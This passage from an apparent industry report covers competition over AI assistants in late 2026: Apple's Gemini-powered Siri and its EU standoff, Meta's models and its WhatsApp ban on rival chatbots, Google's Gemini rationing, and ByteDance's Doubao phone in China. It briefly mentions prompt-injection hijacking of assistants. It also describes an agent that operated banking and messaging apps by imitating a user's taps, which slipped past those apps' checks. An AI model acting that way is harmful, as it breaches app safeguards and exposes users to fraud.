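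The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Apple's sales much either. Its revenue grew by about 15% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, though Siri AI was available for less than two weeks of that year. Sales might have grown faster with a better Siri, but people kept buying iPhones without one, so Apple could wait while other companies spent heavily to find out which models worked.

Apple could also choose between suppliers. Bloomberg reported that Apple had considered Anthropic and judged its model better, but that Google's offer made more financial sense. By late 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close enough in quality that Apple should be able to bargain with all three. Apple would keep the phone, the index of personal data, the connections to apps and the Private Cloud Compute software if it changed supplier.

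On the opposite reading, Apple has become dependent on a direct competitor. To replace the models, Apple would have to train or adapt a new family, shrink some of its members to fit on a phone, and test again whether Siri could reliably find the right email. Apple took two years to get this far. It also has to repeat the distillation to benefit from each new version of Gemini. The companies haven't published terms that show whether Apple could keep using its current models if the agreement ended. Microsoft, by comparison, has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032.

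Google also has a motive to keep its best work for Gemini. For example, it could release a new ability on Android phones several months before offering it to Apple. But upsetting Apple could endanger Google's revenue from iPhone searches, which is far larger than the reported license fee. Court records show that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. If that was 36% of the revenue from those searches, the total was about $56 billion, and Google kept about $36 billion. The American search judgment limits default contracts to one year, so Apple can threaten to move that business every year.

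Public evidence suggests that Apple is in a strong position while using a rival's model, and that its dependence is mostly a future risk. The risk would become serious if people began to choose phones mainly for their assistants, or if one developer's models moved so far ahead that Apple had no alternative. Google's slow year makes the second possibility somewhat less worrying, because Apple still had models good enough to release Siri AI on time in September. An assistant that finds emails and books tables may not need the very best model.

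### Why European iPhones don't have the new Siri

Apple introduced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and announced the same day that people in the EU wouldn't get it on iPhones or iPads. Apple's dispute with the European Commission is about the same duty in the Digital Markets Act that led to the Android order. Siri AI can search a person's messages and operate other apps, so the Commission expects Apple to let other assistants do the same.

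Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that this would give any assistant nearly unlimited access to a phone without adequate safeguards. An assistant could read and send messages, make purchases and open files, and security researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would use the same features as Siri. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

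Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple hadn't produced a solution that complied with the law and had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He also pointed out that Siri AI is "powered by Google".

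The two accounts largely agree on what Apple proposed. Michael Tsai's blog (2026) argues that Trusted System Agent didn't yet exist and that Apple was asking to launch on a promise to give rivals equal access later. Siri would have gained a valuable head start, because it could have built up its users' histories for up to 18 months before then.

Prompt injection makes Apple's security concern real, but Siri faces the same attacks, and Apple released Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes that outside apps already have much freer access on a Mac than on an iPhone or iPad. The DMA explains the difference in availability better than the security risk does, because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under it but not macOS.

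Apple's complaint about timing became stronger in July, when the Commission gave Google until August 2027 to open Android. Until then, Gemini can keep using features that rivals don't have, much like the advantage the Commission refused to give Siri. The Commission can answer that Gemini was already on the market, whereas Apple was asking to create a new advantage, and that Google now has binding deadlines. The Android order still suggests a compromise for the iPhone, in which Apple would open the less risky features at launch and require independent certification for access to stored messages and control of apps, but wouldn't choose the certifiers.

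The Commission said it had a "constructive exchange" with Apple's Tim Cook around the end of June, but Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in early October. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reports that Bloomberg expected no release before 2027 and thought Apple had hoped frustrated customers would turn against the regulator. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, has denied that the company is holding Siri back to punish the EU. Euronext carried a report that Europe accounts for nearly 27% of Apple's sales, though Apple's figure for Europe also includes India, the Middle East and Africa.

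Rivals haven't gained much from the standoff either. Apple has no new features to share with them while Siri AI is absent from European iPhones. ChatGPT and Claude remain ordinary apps there. They compete with a weaker Siri than in the United States, but they can't search a user's messages or operate other apps in either place.

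## Meta: frontier AI distributed through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook

Apple controls the iPhone but depends on Google for much of the technology in Siri. Meta, by contrast, trains its own frontier model and owns some of the world's most popular apps, but most people open those apps on phones that run Apple's or Google's software. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger between July and September 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

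Meta can place an assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, but it can't make the phone's power button open the assistant or let the assistant operate other apps. Meta also has to follow the phone makers' rules. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta told investors that this would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022.

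### Whether Meta sells computing power

Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly twice that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta still rents capacity from other companies. In 2025 it signed a six-year contract with Google Cloud worth at least $10 billion, according to TechRound, and it already used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The Google contract averages about $1.7 billion a year, far less than the $135 billion or more that Meta expects to spend on its own facilities and equipment in 2026.

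Meta may become a cloud provider itself. On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell its excess computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Meta's shares rose by more than 10%. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI processors and have Meta as a key customer, fell by 10.8% and 12.4% (The News International, 2026, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*). On July 9, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). Meta doesn't appear to have opened such a business since.

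A cloud business would give Meta another use for its data centers if its AI products disappoint, which probably explains investors' enthusiasm. Amazon can rent out processors that its own AI models don't need, whereas Meta has to earn back its spending through advertising and its own AI products. In the cloud market, Meta would have to compete with companies that have spent nearly twenty years building the security, storage and support that business customers expect. Serving a few large AI developers that need little beyond processors would be easier.

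### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the parameters online about a week later. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use. Llama 3.1 followed a year later. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time.

Anyone could download these models, change them and run them without paying Meta, with some restrictions. For example, from Llama 2 on, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which excluded its largest competitors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore objected to Meta calling the models open source.

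Zuckerberg explained why Meta published its models in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that publishing them didn't undercut Meta's revenue because Meta didn't sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and the tools for running it, and compared this to what happened when Meta published its server designs. Other companies had adopted the designs, suppliers had standardized on them, and Meta had saved billions of dollars.

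The decision to publish a model would be harder for a company that sells access to it, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose Meta spends $5 billion a year running Llama, and publishing the model lets outside engineers find a way to cut that cost by 10%. Meta would save $500 million a year. An independent lab with the same costs would save as much, but if it earned $3 billion a year from selling access to its model, publishing would put most of that revenue at risk. Free models also push down the prices that OpenAI and Google can charge, which suits Meta because it competes with them for people's attention but not for model sales.

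The policy had disadvantages for Meta too. Businesses that ran Llama in the cloud paid Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the processors. Some companies that hosted Llama shared revenue with Meta, as court filings in a copyright case later revealed, but Meta couldn't earn the rest because it had no cloud business of its own. Competitors could also study Llama and build on it, and Meta couldn't recall a model once people had downloaded it.

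### From Llama to Muse

Meta's models became less competitive in 2025. In April, Meta released two Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth. It also admitted that a high score on a popular public ranking came from an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that people couldn't download. By then the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing open-weight models that many programmers preferred.

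Zuckerberg responded by reorganizing Meta's AI research. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. That October, Zuckerberg told investors that he was focused on making Meta "the leading frontier AI lab", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* (2025).

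Meta's policy on open weights changed at about the same time. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model, though Meta said it hoped to publish later versions. Muse Wonder followed in the third quarter, and Meta doesn't appear to have published its weights either. So Meta now decides model by model whether to publish weights, and its best models are closed.

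Safety explains only part of this change. Meta calls Muse Wonder its first frontier model, which implies that Muse Spark fell short of the frontier, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed too. Meta may have had specific safety concerns about Muse Spark, since a model can be dangerous without being the best. But the commercial reasons for publishing had also weakened. Training costs had risen, Chinese companies were already supplying free models, and a company that plans to sell computing power might also want to sell access to a model that nobody else can host.

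Meta also uses the name Muse for a personal agent. On October 21, 2026, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that they did so in a month and a half, which implies a launch in early September. Veiga dates the launch to August, and a gradual release could explain the difference.

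Ten million Muse accounts is a quick start for a new product but small next to Meta's audience. Facebook alone had about 205 million daily users in the two countries at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the figure, and the number of Muse accounts is about 5% of that. Setting up an account also takes less commitment than using an agent every week, and Meta hasn't said how many people use the agent weekly.

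Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion works out to about $18 per daily user, or $71 a year. The figure is much higher in North America, where Facebook took in about $68 per monthly user in the last three months of 2023. If 10 million people each brought in $300 a year, the total would be $3 billion, or about 2% of Meta's capital spending for 2026. Muse would need hundreds of millions of users to pay for investment on that scale, and Meta's apps are the obvious place to find them.

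### How Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp

Meta builds its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Other companies' assistants had to use the WhatsApp Business API, the interface that businesses such as airlines and shops use to connect their systems to WhatsApp to send updates and answer customers. People could save ChatGPT's number as a contact and message it without installing another app. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

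On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban companies from the interface if their main offering was a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026. Excluding these companies cost Meta little revenue, because the old terms let businesses answer users' messages for free and an assistant sends almost nothing but answers.

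The complaints to the European Commission came from small companies. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) lists the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish competitor and the California company behind the assistant Poke. Authorities in Italy and Brazil also took up the matter.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Meta bans new general-purpose assistants from the business interface |
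| November 25, 2025 | Italy's competition authority starts proceedings for an interim order |
| December 4, 2025 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| January 2026 | The ban reaches existing providers; Brazil's authority orders Meta to suspend it there |
| February 9, 2026 | The Commission tells Meta it may impose an interim order |
| March 4, 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
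| April 15, 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee and extends its case to Italy |
| June 9, 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |

### What the Commission had to show

The European Commission can issue an interim order before it has proved its case, if two conditions are met. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the company's conduct must break competition law "at first sight", and there must be an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

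To meet the first condition, the Commission found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and had probably abused this position by refusing access. EU law doesn't usually make a dominant company share what it has built. A rival that has never had access generally has to show that it can't compete without access. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it used to give.

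The Commission also described the interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". That wording matters because the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that access needn't be indispensable if the owner built a platform for others to use. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend partly on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. The Android Auto ruling should make that question less of an obstacle for the Commission, since Meta built the interface for other companies.

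Urgency is harder to judge. The Commission feared that the market for assistants might tip toward Meta before the investigation ended. There was little sign of this in the United States, where almost nobody in Zou's survey relied on Meta AI, but WhatsApp is much more important in Europe. Most of ChatGPT's users reached it without WhatsApp, but under the ban a start-up whose customers know it only as a WhatsApp contact could lose nearly all of them in a day, and would not get them back by winning a court case three years later.

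### Why the fee counted as a ban

Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but she gave no figures. TechCrunch reported in March that Meta would charge about 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country.

If an assistant sends someone ten replies a day, or 300 a month, its maker would owe Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month for that person at Meta's rates, on top of the cost of running the AI model. A standard paid subscription to ChatGPT costs a little over €20 a month, and most people use assistants for free. The maker could charge by the message, but it would then compete with Meta AI, which is free and in the same app. On these numbers, the Commission's conclusion that the fee was "in practice equivalent"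 to the ban is well founded.

Meta offered rival chatbots a month of free access to WhatsApp in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. That wouldn't have helped a company decide whether to build a business on WhatsApp. The EU order requires Meta to restore the terms from before October 15, 2025, and keep them until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue and impose daily penalties.

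### Meta's defense

Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The company complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it.

The Commission published the full decision on October 20, 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarizes three arguments the Commission rejected: that assistants don't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee restored meaningful access.

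The first argument holds for ChatGPT, which people can easily install as an app, but is much weaker for small companies. The second has some basis, because an assistant that chats all day sends far more messages than a shop that confirms orders. But Meta could have limited the number of messages, and it had carried this traffic until January. Ribera said that under the order, Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing.

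Meta's complaint about free access has more merit than its defense of the fee. Under the order, Meta may have to carry a growing volume of messages for three years without charging even the cost of delivery. OpenAI and Microsoft can benefit as much as the start-ups that complained. A fee based on cost would have been fairer, but the Commission would first have had to calculate it, probably in a dispute with Meta, while the rivals waited for access.

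### Italy, Brazil and the position now

Italy acted before the Commission. Its competition authority was already investigating whether Meta had abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it widened that case to cover the ban. It then imposed its own interim order, as escadas recounts in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The Italian case therefore also concerns how Meta places its own assistant, which the Commission's order does not address.

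In Brazil, where 99% of smartphone owners have WhatsApp, the competition authority found preliminary evidence that Meta dominated messaging. PPC Land reports that the authority suspended the ban there and set fines of 250,000 reais a day. The European, Italian and Brazilian orders are all provisional.

Meta had until June 16 to comply with the EU order. Steptoe wrote after the deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether rivals had regained access. No court appears to have suspended the order since then, and the main investigation continues without a deadline. Meta has some reason to hope it could win on appeal. In 2001 the Commission issued a similar order against IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, but a court suspended it within months and the Commission eventually withdrew it. The only other interim order under the current law, against the chipmaker Broadcom in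 2019, ended in a settlement about a year after the case began.

The Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta because no obligation in the Digital Markets Act fits. Steptoe points out that the act requires Meta to open WhatsApp to other messaging services but doesn't mention AI assistants in the business interface. Google must open Android whether or not abuse is proven, but the access Meta has to give will end unless the Commission proves its case in full. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* treats the two decisions as parts of one strategy on AI assistants. Meta could also benefit from that strategy. If it brings Muse to Europe, it can ask Google for the same Android features as any other rival of Gemini.

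### Google's rationing of Gemini

While Meta was restricting other companies' access to WhatsApp, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report on Google's decision. The report, published on June 28, 2026, said Google had told Meta this around March. The shortage delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to Reuters' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). Several other Google customers were also affected, but less severely, because Meta's demand was unusually high. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't immediately confirm the account.

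Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and safety work, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). After Google limited Meta's access, the company moved some of the work to Muse Spark and told employees to use fewer tokens. Earlier in June, The Information reported that Meta was building a system to track employees' AI use in real time and set budgets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

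Meta was short of AI capacity in June, yet in July it was planning to sell excess computing power. Both were possible because Gemini is a closed model that Meta can't run in its own data centers. Meta can use its spare processors only for models it owns or can download, which gave it a practical reason to replace Gemini with Muse Spark even if Gemini was better at the job.

The reports don't suggest that Google tried to weaken a competitor. Google was short of capacity, it restricted other customers too, and it lost sales by turning Meta down. Still, a supplier loses little by disfavoring a rival during a shortage. Outsiders would need to know what share of its request each customer received to tell whether Google treated Meta worse than a non-competing customer of similar size.

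### Limits on rivals' coding tools

Google, Microsoft and Meta also restricted their own employees' use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools in the first half of 2026. Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese roundup, collects the original reports:

- **Google.** The Los Angeles Times reported on April 22 that Google had barred most employees from using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, citing security concerns. Employees could ask for an exception if they had a business reason.
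- **Microsoft.** The Verge reported on May 14 that Microsoft was canceling most of its internal Claude Code licenses and moving developers to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. On June 10 it reported that Microsoft had restricted employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's requirements for retaining data.
- **Meta.** The Information reported on June 29 that Meta was limiting the use of Claude and Codex in building its AI models.

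Google valued Claude Code enough to let some Google DeepMind teams keep using it, including people who worked on Gemini. Some employees without access thought Google's own models were worse at coding. At the same time, Google was setting AI-use targets for some engineers that could affect their performance reviews. Gemini 4 has since narrowed the gap in coding, so the restriction probably hurts Google less now than it did in April.

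Microsoft also had a commercial motive. Claude Code was popular with its developers, but Microsoft paid Anthropic for each license, and developers who moved to GitHub Copilot would help test a product that Microsoft sells. It objected to Fable 5, however, because its lawyers were concerned that Anthropic might keep customer data, internal code and confidential information. Microsoft offers Claude to its own customers, so it was more cautious with its own secrets than its sales pages might lead those customers to expect.

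Meta was concerned that output from rivals' models might end up in its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. An engineer might ask Claude to write a thousand programming exercises, save them in a shared folder and forget where they came from. If a colleague later used the folder to train Muse, Meta would have trained a competing model on Claude's output without anyone intending to. Limiting the use of rivals' AI tools slows Meta's engineers down, but without limits Meta would struggle to prove that its models' abilities were its own work if Anthropic or OpenAI challenged it.

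## Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei: platform owners in China

People in China use Tencent's WeChat to send messages, pay, shop, hail taxis and deal with government offices. WeChat and its Chinese version together have 1.45 billion monthly accounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). Someone who gets a message proposing dinner can book a table and pay the bill in the restaurant's "mini program", a small app that runs inside WeChat. Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, offers a similar range of services. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, compares such super-apps to operating systems, because developers build for them much as they build for Android or Windows. Sacks also calls them walled gardens, because they share little data with one another.

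OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and China blocks Google's services, so the Chinese companies compete mostly with each other at home. Android phones there also lack Google's apps. Each manufacturer supplies its own app store and assistant, so no company can make its assistant the default on most of the country's phones.

### What each company controls

| Company | Computing | Main routes to users | Models | Assistants |
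|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China's largest cloud, its own AI chips | Taobao, Alipay, the map app Amap | Qwen | Qwen |
| Tencent | Tencent Cloud | WeChat, QQ, games | Hunyuan, or Hy | Xiaowei, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy |
| ByteDance | Volcano Engine cloud | Douyin, the office app Feishu | Doubao | Doubao |
| Huawei | Ascend chips, Huawei Cloud | Phones that run HarmonyOS | Pangu | Celia |

Alibaba comes closest to Google's combination of assets, though it has no phone operating system. Developers around the world use its open-weight Qwen models. Since January 2026, the Qwen app has been able to order goods from Taobao and pay with Alipay. 虎嗅's *豆包二代手机幕后* (2026) cites a report that Qwen will also supply AI features for iPhones in China, where Apple can't rely on Google.

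Tencent caught up late, releasing Hy3 in July 2026 and Hy4 in November. According to Tencent's results announcement (2026), Hy4 was first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a ranking of how well models carry out tasks, as of November 6. This is only one day's position on one ranking, and it doesn't place Hy4 level with the best American models.

Tencent is gradually introducing Xiaowei, its assistant inside WeChat, and connecting it to mini programs and WeChat's shops. Xiaowei has 30 million daily users, about 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts. WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, has more than 10 million daily users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said WorkBuddy's revenue was running at more than $500 million a year, but 虎嗅's *小微日活3000万* (2026) points out that Tencent based this figure on a single week's revenue, around the time a free offer ended. WorkBuddy also runs many other developers'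 models, so Tencent has to pass on some of that revenue. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculated that the new AI products and the Hy models together reduced Tencent's operating profit for the quarter by 15.2 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion).

ByteDance's Doubao was China's most popular stand-alone AI app in late 2025, and the company can promote it on Douyin. Like Alibaba and Tencent, ByteDance has no phone operating system.

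Huawei has its own mobile operating system, HarmonyOS, and recent versions no longer run Android apps. But Huawei has no messaging or shopping app on the scale of WeChat or Taobao, and Tencent has objected to its AI features. In 2017, Tencent complained to regulators about a phone from Honor, then a Huawei brand, that suggested restaurants based on people's WeChat conversations. In late 2025, according to Sacks, WeChat users reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant, Celia, from starting calls. Huawei's Pangu models matter less to the rest of the industry than its Ascend chips, which other Chinese developers buy when they can't get Nvidia's.

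### The phone that operated other companies' apps

On December 1, 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone for developers and industry professionals, at 3,499 yuan ($495). ByteDance's Doubao assistant was part of the phone's system software. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. The assistant could operate Alibaba's Taobao, as well as JD.com, Pinduoduo and the travel service Trip.com.

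ByteDance had no agreement with most of these companies, but the assistant could operate their apps without one. It took an image of the screen, worked out what the buttons did, and produced the same signals as a finger tapping or swiping. ZTE had given it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally reserve for their own system components, according to experts quoted in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). This gave the assistant the kind of operating-system access that the European Commission later ordered Google to give Gemini's rivals.

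Within days, WeChat showed people who used the assistant to run it a warning about an "abnormality in the login environment" and logged them out. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that its existing security controls might have been triggered. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users through their apps to turn the assistant off. By December 6, Taobao and three other Alibaba apps were reportedly blocking logins too (Pandaily, *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch*, 2025).

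ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only with the user's consent and didn't make payments, verify identity, store screen content in the cloud or use that content for training. But the company disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, and soon limited its use in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward people for activity. Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a person familiar with the matter denied this to TechNode (*ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone*, 2025).

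The apps' owners had real security reasons to object. A bank that can't distinguish the assistant's taps from its customer's can't easily spot fraud, and an attacker who took control of the assistant could use every app the customer had open. Sacks describes a widely shared video in which a user's bank balance, visible on the phone, also appeared on other devices logged in to Doubao. On the day of the launch, a Chinese cloud-computing standards committee published guidelines prohibiting agents from getting around an app's checks by imitating a user. The committee recommended requiring permission from both the user and the app, but acknowledged that this would take time to build.

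Security and commercial motives are hard to separate here. When someone asks an assistant for the cheapest headphones, the assistant can choose the shop, and Taobao loses the chance to show that person advertisements or other products. Alibaba lets its own assistant, Qwen, shop on Taobao. It can vouch for Qwen's security, but it also profits if people have to use Qwen to shop there.

### What happened when ByteDance asked permission

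ByteDance and ZTE returned with a phone for ordinary consumers, the NaviX Ultra. On September 14, 2026, two days before the phone went on sale, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules under which app developers could allow or refuse automation. Developers could set different permissions for each app, page and type of action. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate an outside app only if its developer had agreed. After that, it would gradually begin to operate apps whose developers hadn't replied, starting with lower-risk apps.

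On launch day, reporters from 每日经济新闻 (2026) asked ByteDance's assistant to post, order food and shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao. It couldn't complete any of these tasks inside the apps, but it could use ByteDance's products. On September 24, users began reporting that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant hadn't touched the game, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

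Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 151 apps had refused when the 30 days ended on October 14. They included 65 apps linked to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to the delivery company Meituan. Later updates raised the total to 155. People can still use all of these apps by hand.

The list doesn't include the apps' reasons for refusing. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests that messaging apps refused over privacy, shopping apps over liability for payments, banks over identity checks, and games over cheating. These explanations don't fit the AI apps that refused, such as DeepSeek, Kimi, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. 吕 attributes their refusal to competition with Doubao, which is more plausible.

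GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) argues that apps with their own steady traffic tended to refuse, while those that depend on outside orders waited or stayed open. This explains Tencent's position better than it explains why JD.com, Bilibili and iQiyi, which also have large audiences, were not among the apps that refused. Their absence doesn't prove they agreed, because ByteDance treats silence as permission after 30 days.

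### What an agent can do with the phone but not the apps

ByteDance had a capable model and, through ZTE, deep access to the phone, but neither gave it the right to act inside WeChat. The Commission's Android order requires Google to open the operating system but doesn't require other companies' apps to accept an agent, so a similar order wouldn't have solved ByteDance's problem.

Tencent loses very little by keeping ByteDance's assistant out of WeChat. ByteDance pays nothing for access, so Tencent gives up no wholesale revenue, and people who can't use the assistant in WeChat open WeChat themselves. Users can give up a phone that can't run WeChat properly much more easily than they can give up WeChat. According to 虎嗅, the first Doubao phone resold for more than 10,000 yuan at its peak, then for 2,000 to 3,000 after Tencent and Alibaba restricted it. Fading novelty probably contributed to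 the fall.

China Central Television (2026) compares ByteDance's protocol to the robots protocol, which websites use to tell search engines which pages they may copy. Websites resisted search engines at first, but most eventually let them in. The comparison may be too optimistic about agents. A website that blocks a search engine loses visitors, whereas almost everyone in China already uses WeChat. Search engines also sent websites visitors who saw their advertisements, while an agent that completes the purchase itself may send none. ByteDance would probably have to offer the large apps something in return, such as a commission or a guarantee to compensate customers for mistakes.

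Without access to the large apps, the assistant also becomes less neutral. If it can order only from ByteDance and companies that haven't refused it, it will send them business even when Taobao has the better price.

Tencent can connect Xiaowei to WeChat mini programs that already handle bookings and payments, without asking a phone maker for special permissions. Xiaowei has no comparable access to apps outside WeChat, but people in China can do many everyday tasks without leaving WeChat.

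Chinese authorities could change this balance. In September 2021 the industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services, and Taobao began accepting WeChat's payment service in 2024. No authority appears to have ordered apps to admit AI agents. A similar conflict arose outside China in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

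### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models as open weights but has kept some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. Tencent published Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Hy4, on November 18, 2026, and Huawei has published some Pangu models. ByteDance has mostly kept its main Doubao models closed, though it released a smaller open-weight model, Seed-OSS, in 2025.

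Alibaba has a commercial reason to give Qwen away that Meta lacked with Llama. A business that adopts Qwen can rent the processors to run it from Alibaba Cloud, so a free model can bring in paying cloud customers. Open weights also let foreign companies that worry about sending data to China run Qwen on their own machines.

The shortage of processors gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their models. If 1,000 foreign companies each needed 20 processors to run a model, serving them directly would take 20,000 from the developer's limited supply. If the developer publishes the model, the companies use their own processors, often from Nvidia. The developer gives up the revenue from serving them but gains users and outside engineers who improve the software.

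A company with distribution can also benefit from models it didn't make. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models. Tencent can switch among them as they improve, much as Microsoft does with Copilot, and use less of its own scarce training capacity.

### How US chip controls reach Tencent's next model

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times since. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia processors abroad, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia.

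A US rule that took effect in mid-November 2026 restricts this route. Overseas data centers can't supply Chinese companies with computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A processor's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022,

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

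The limit is therefore equal to about 760 H100s (12 million ÷ 15,800). Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia chips to train MAI-Base-2.

Lau told investors that the rule would affect the training of Tencent's models and that the next version would take longer. Running existing models and renting out cloud capacity were unaffected for now. To secure capacity, Tencent had already raised its capital spending to 81.4 billion yuan (about $11.5 billion) between July and September, more than six times the figure a year earlier but about 15% of Amazon's. It also prepaid 86 billion yuan for computing power, and Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that it will withdraw from some of the prepaid contracts.

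Export controls create demand for Huawei's chips, although Huawei has needed more chips and much more electricity to match Nvidia. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system with 72 chips and used about four times the electricity. A developer in China can accept that trade-off if electricity is easier to get than Nvidia chips. The shortage of chips also encourages developers to design models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed to run them.

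### How large a share Chinese models have

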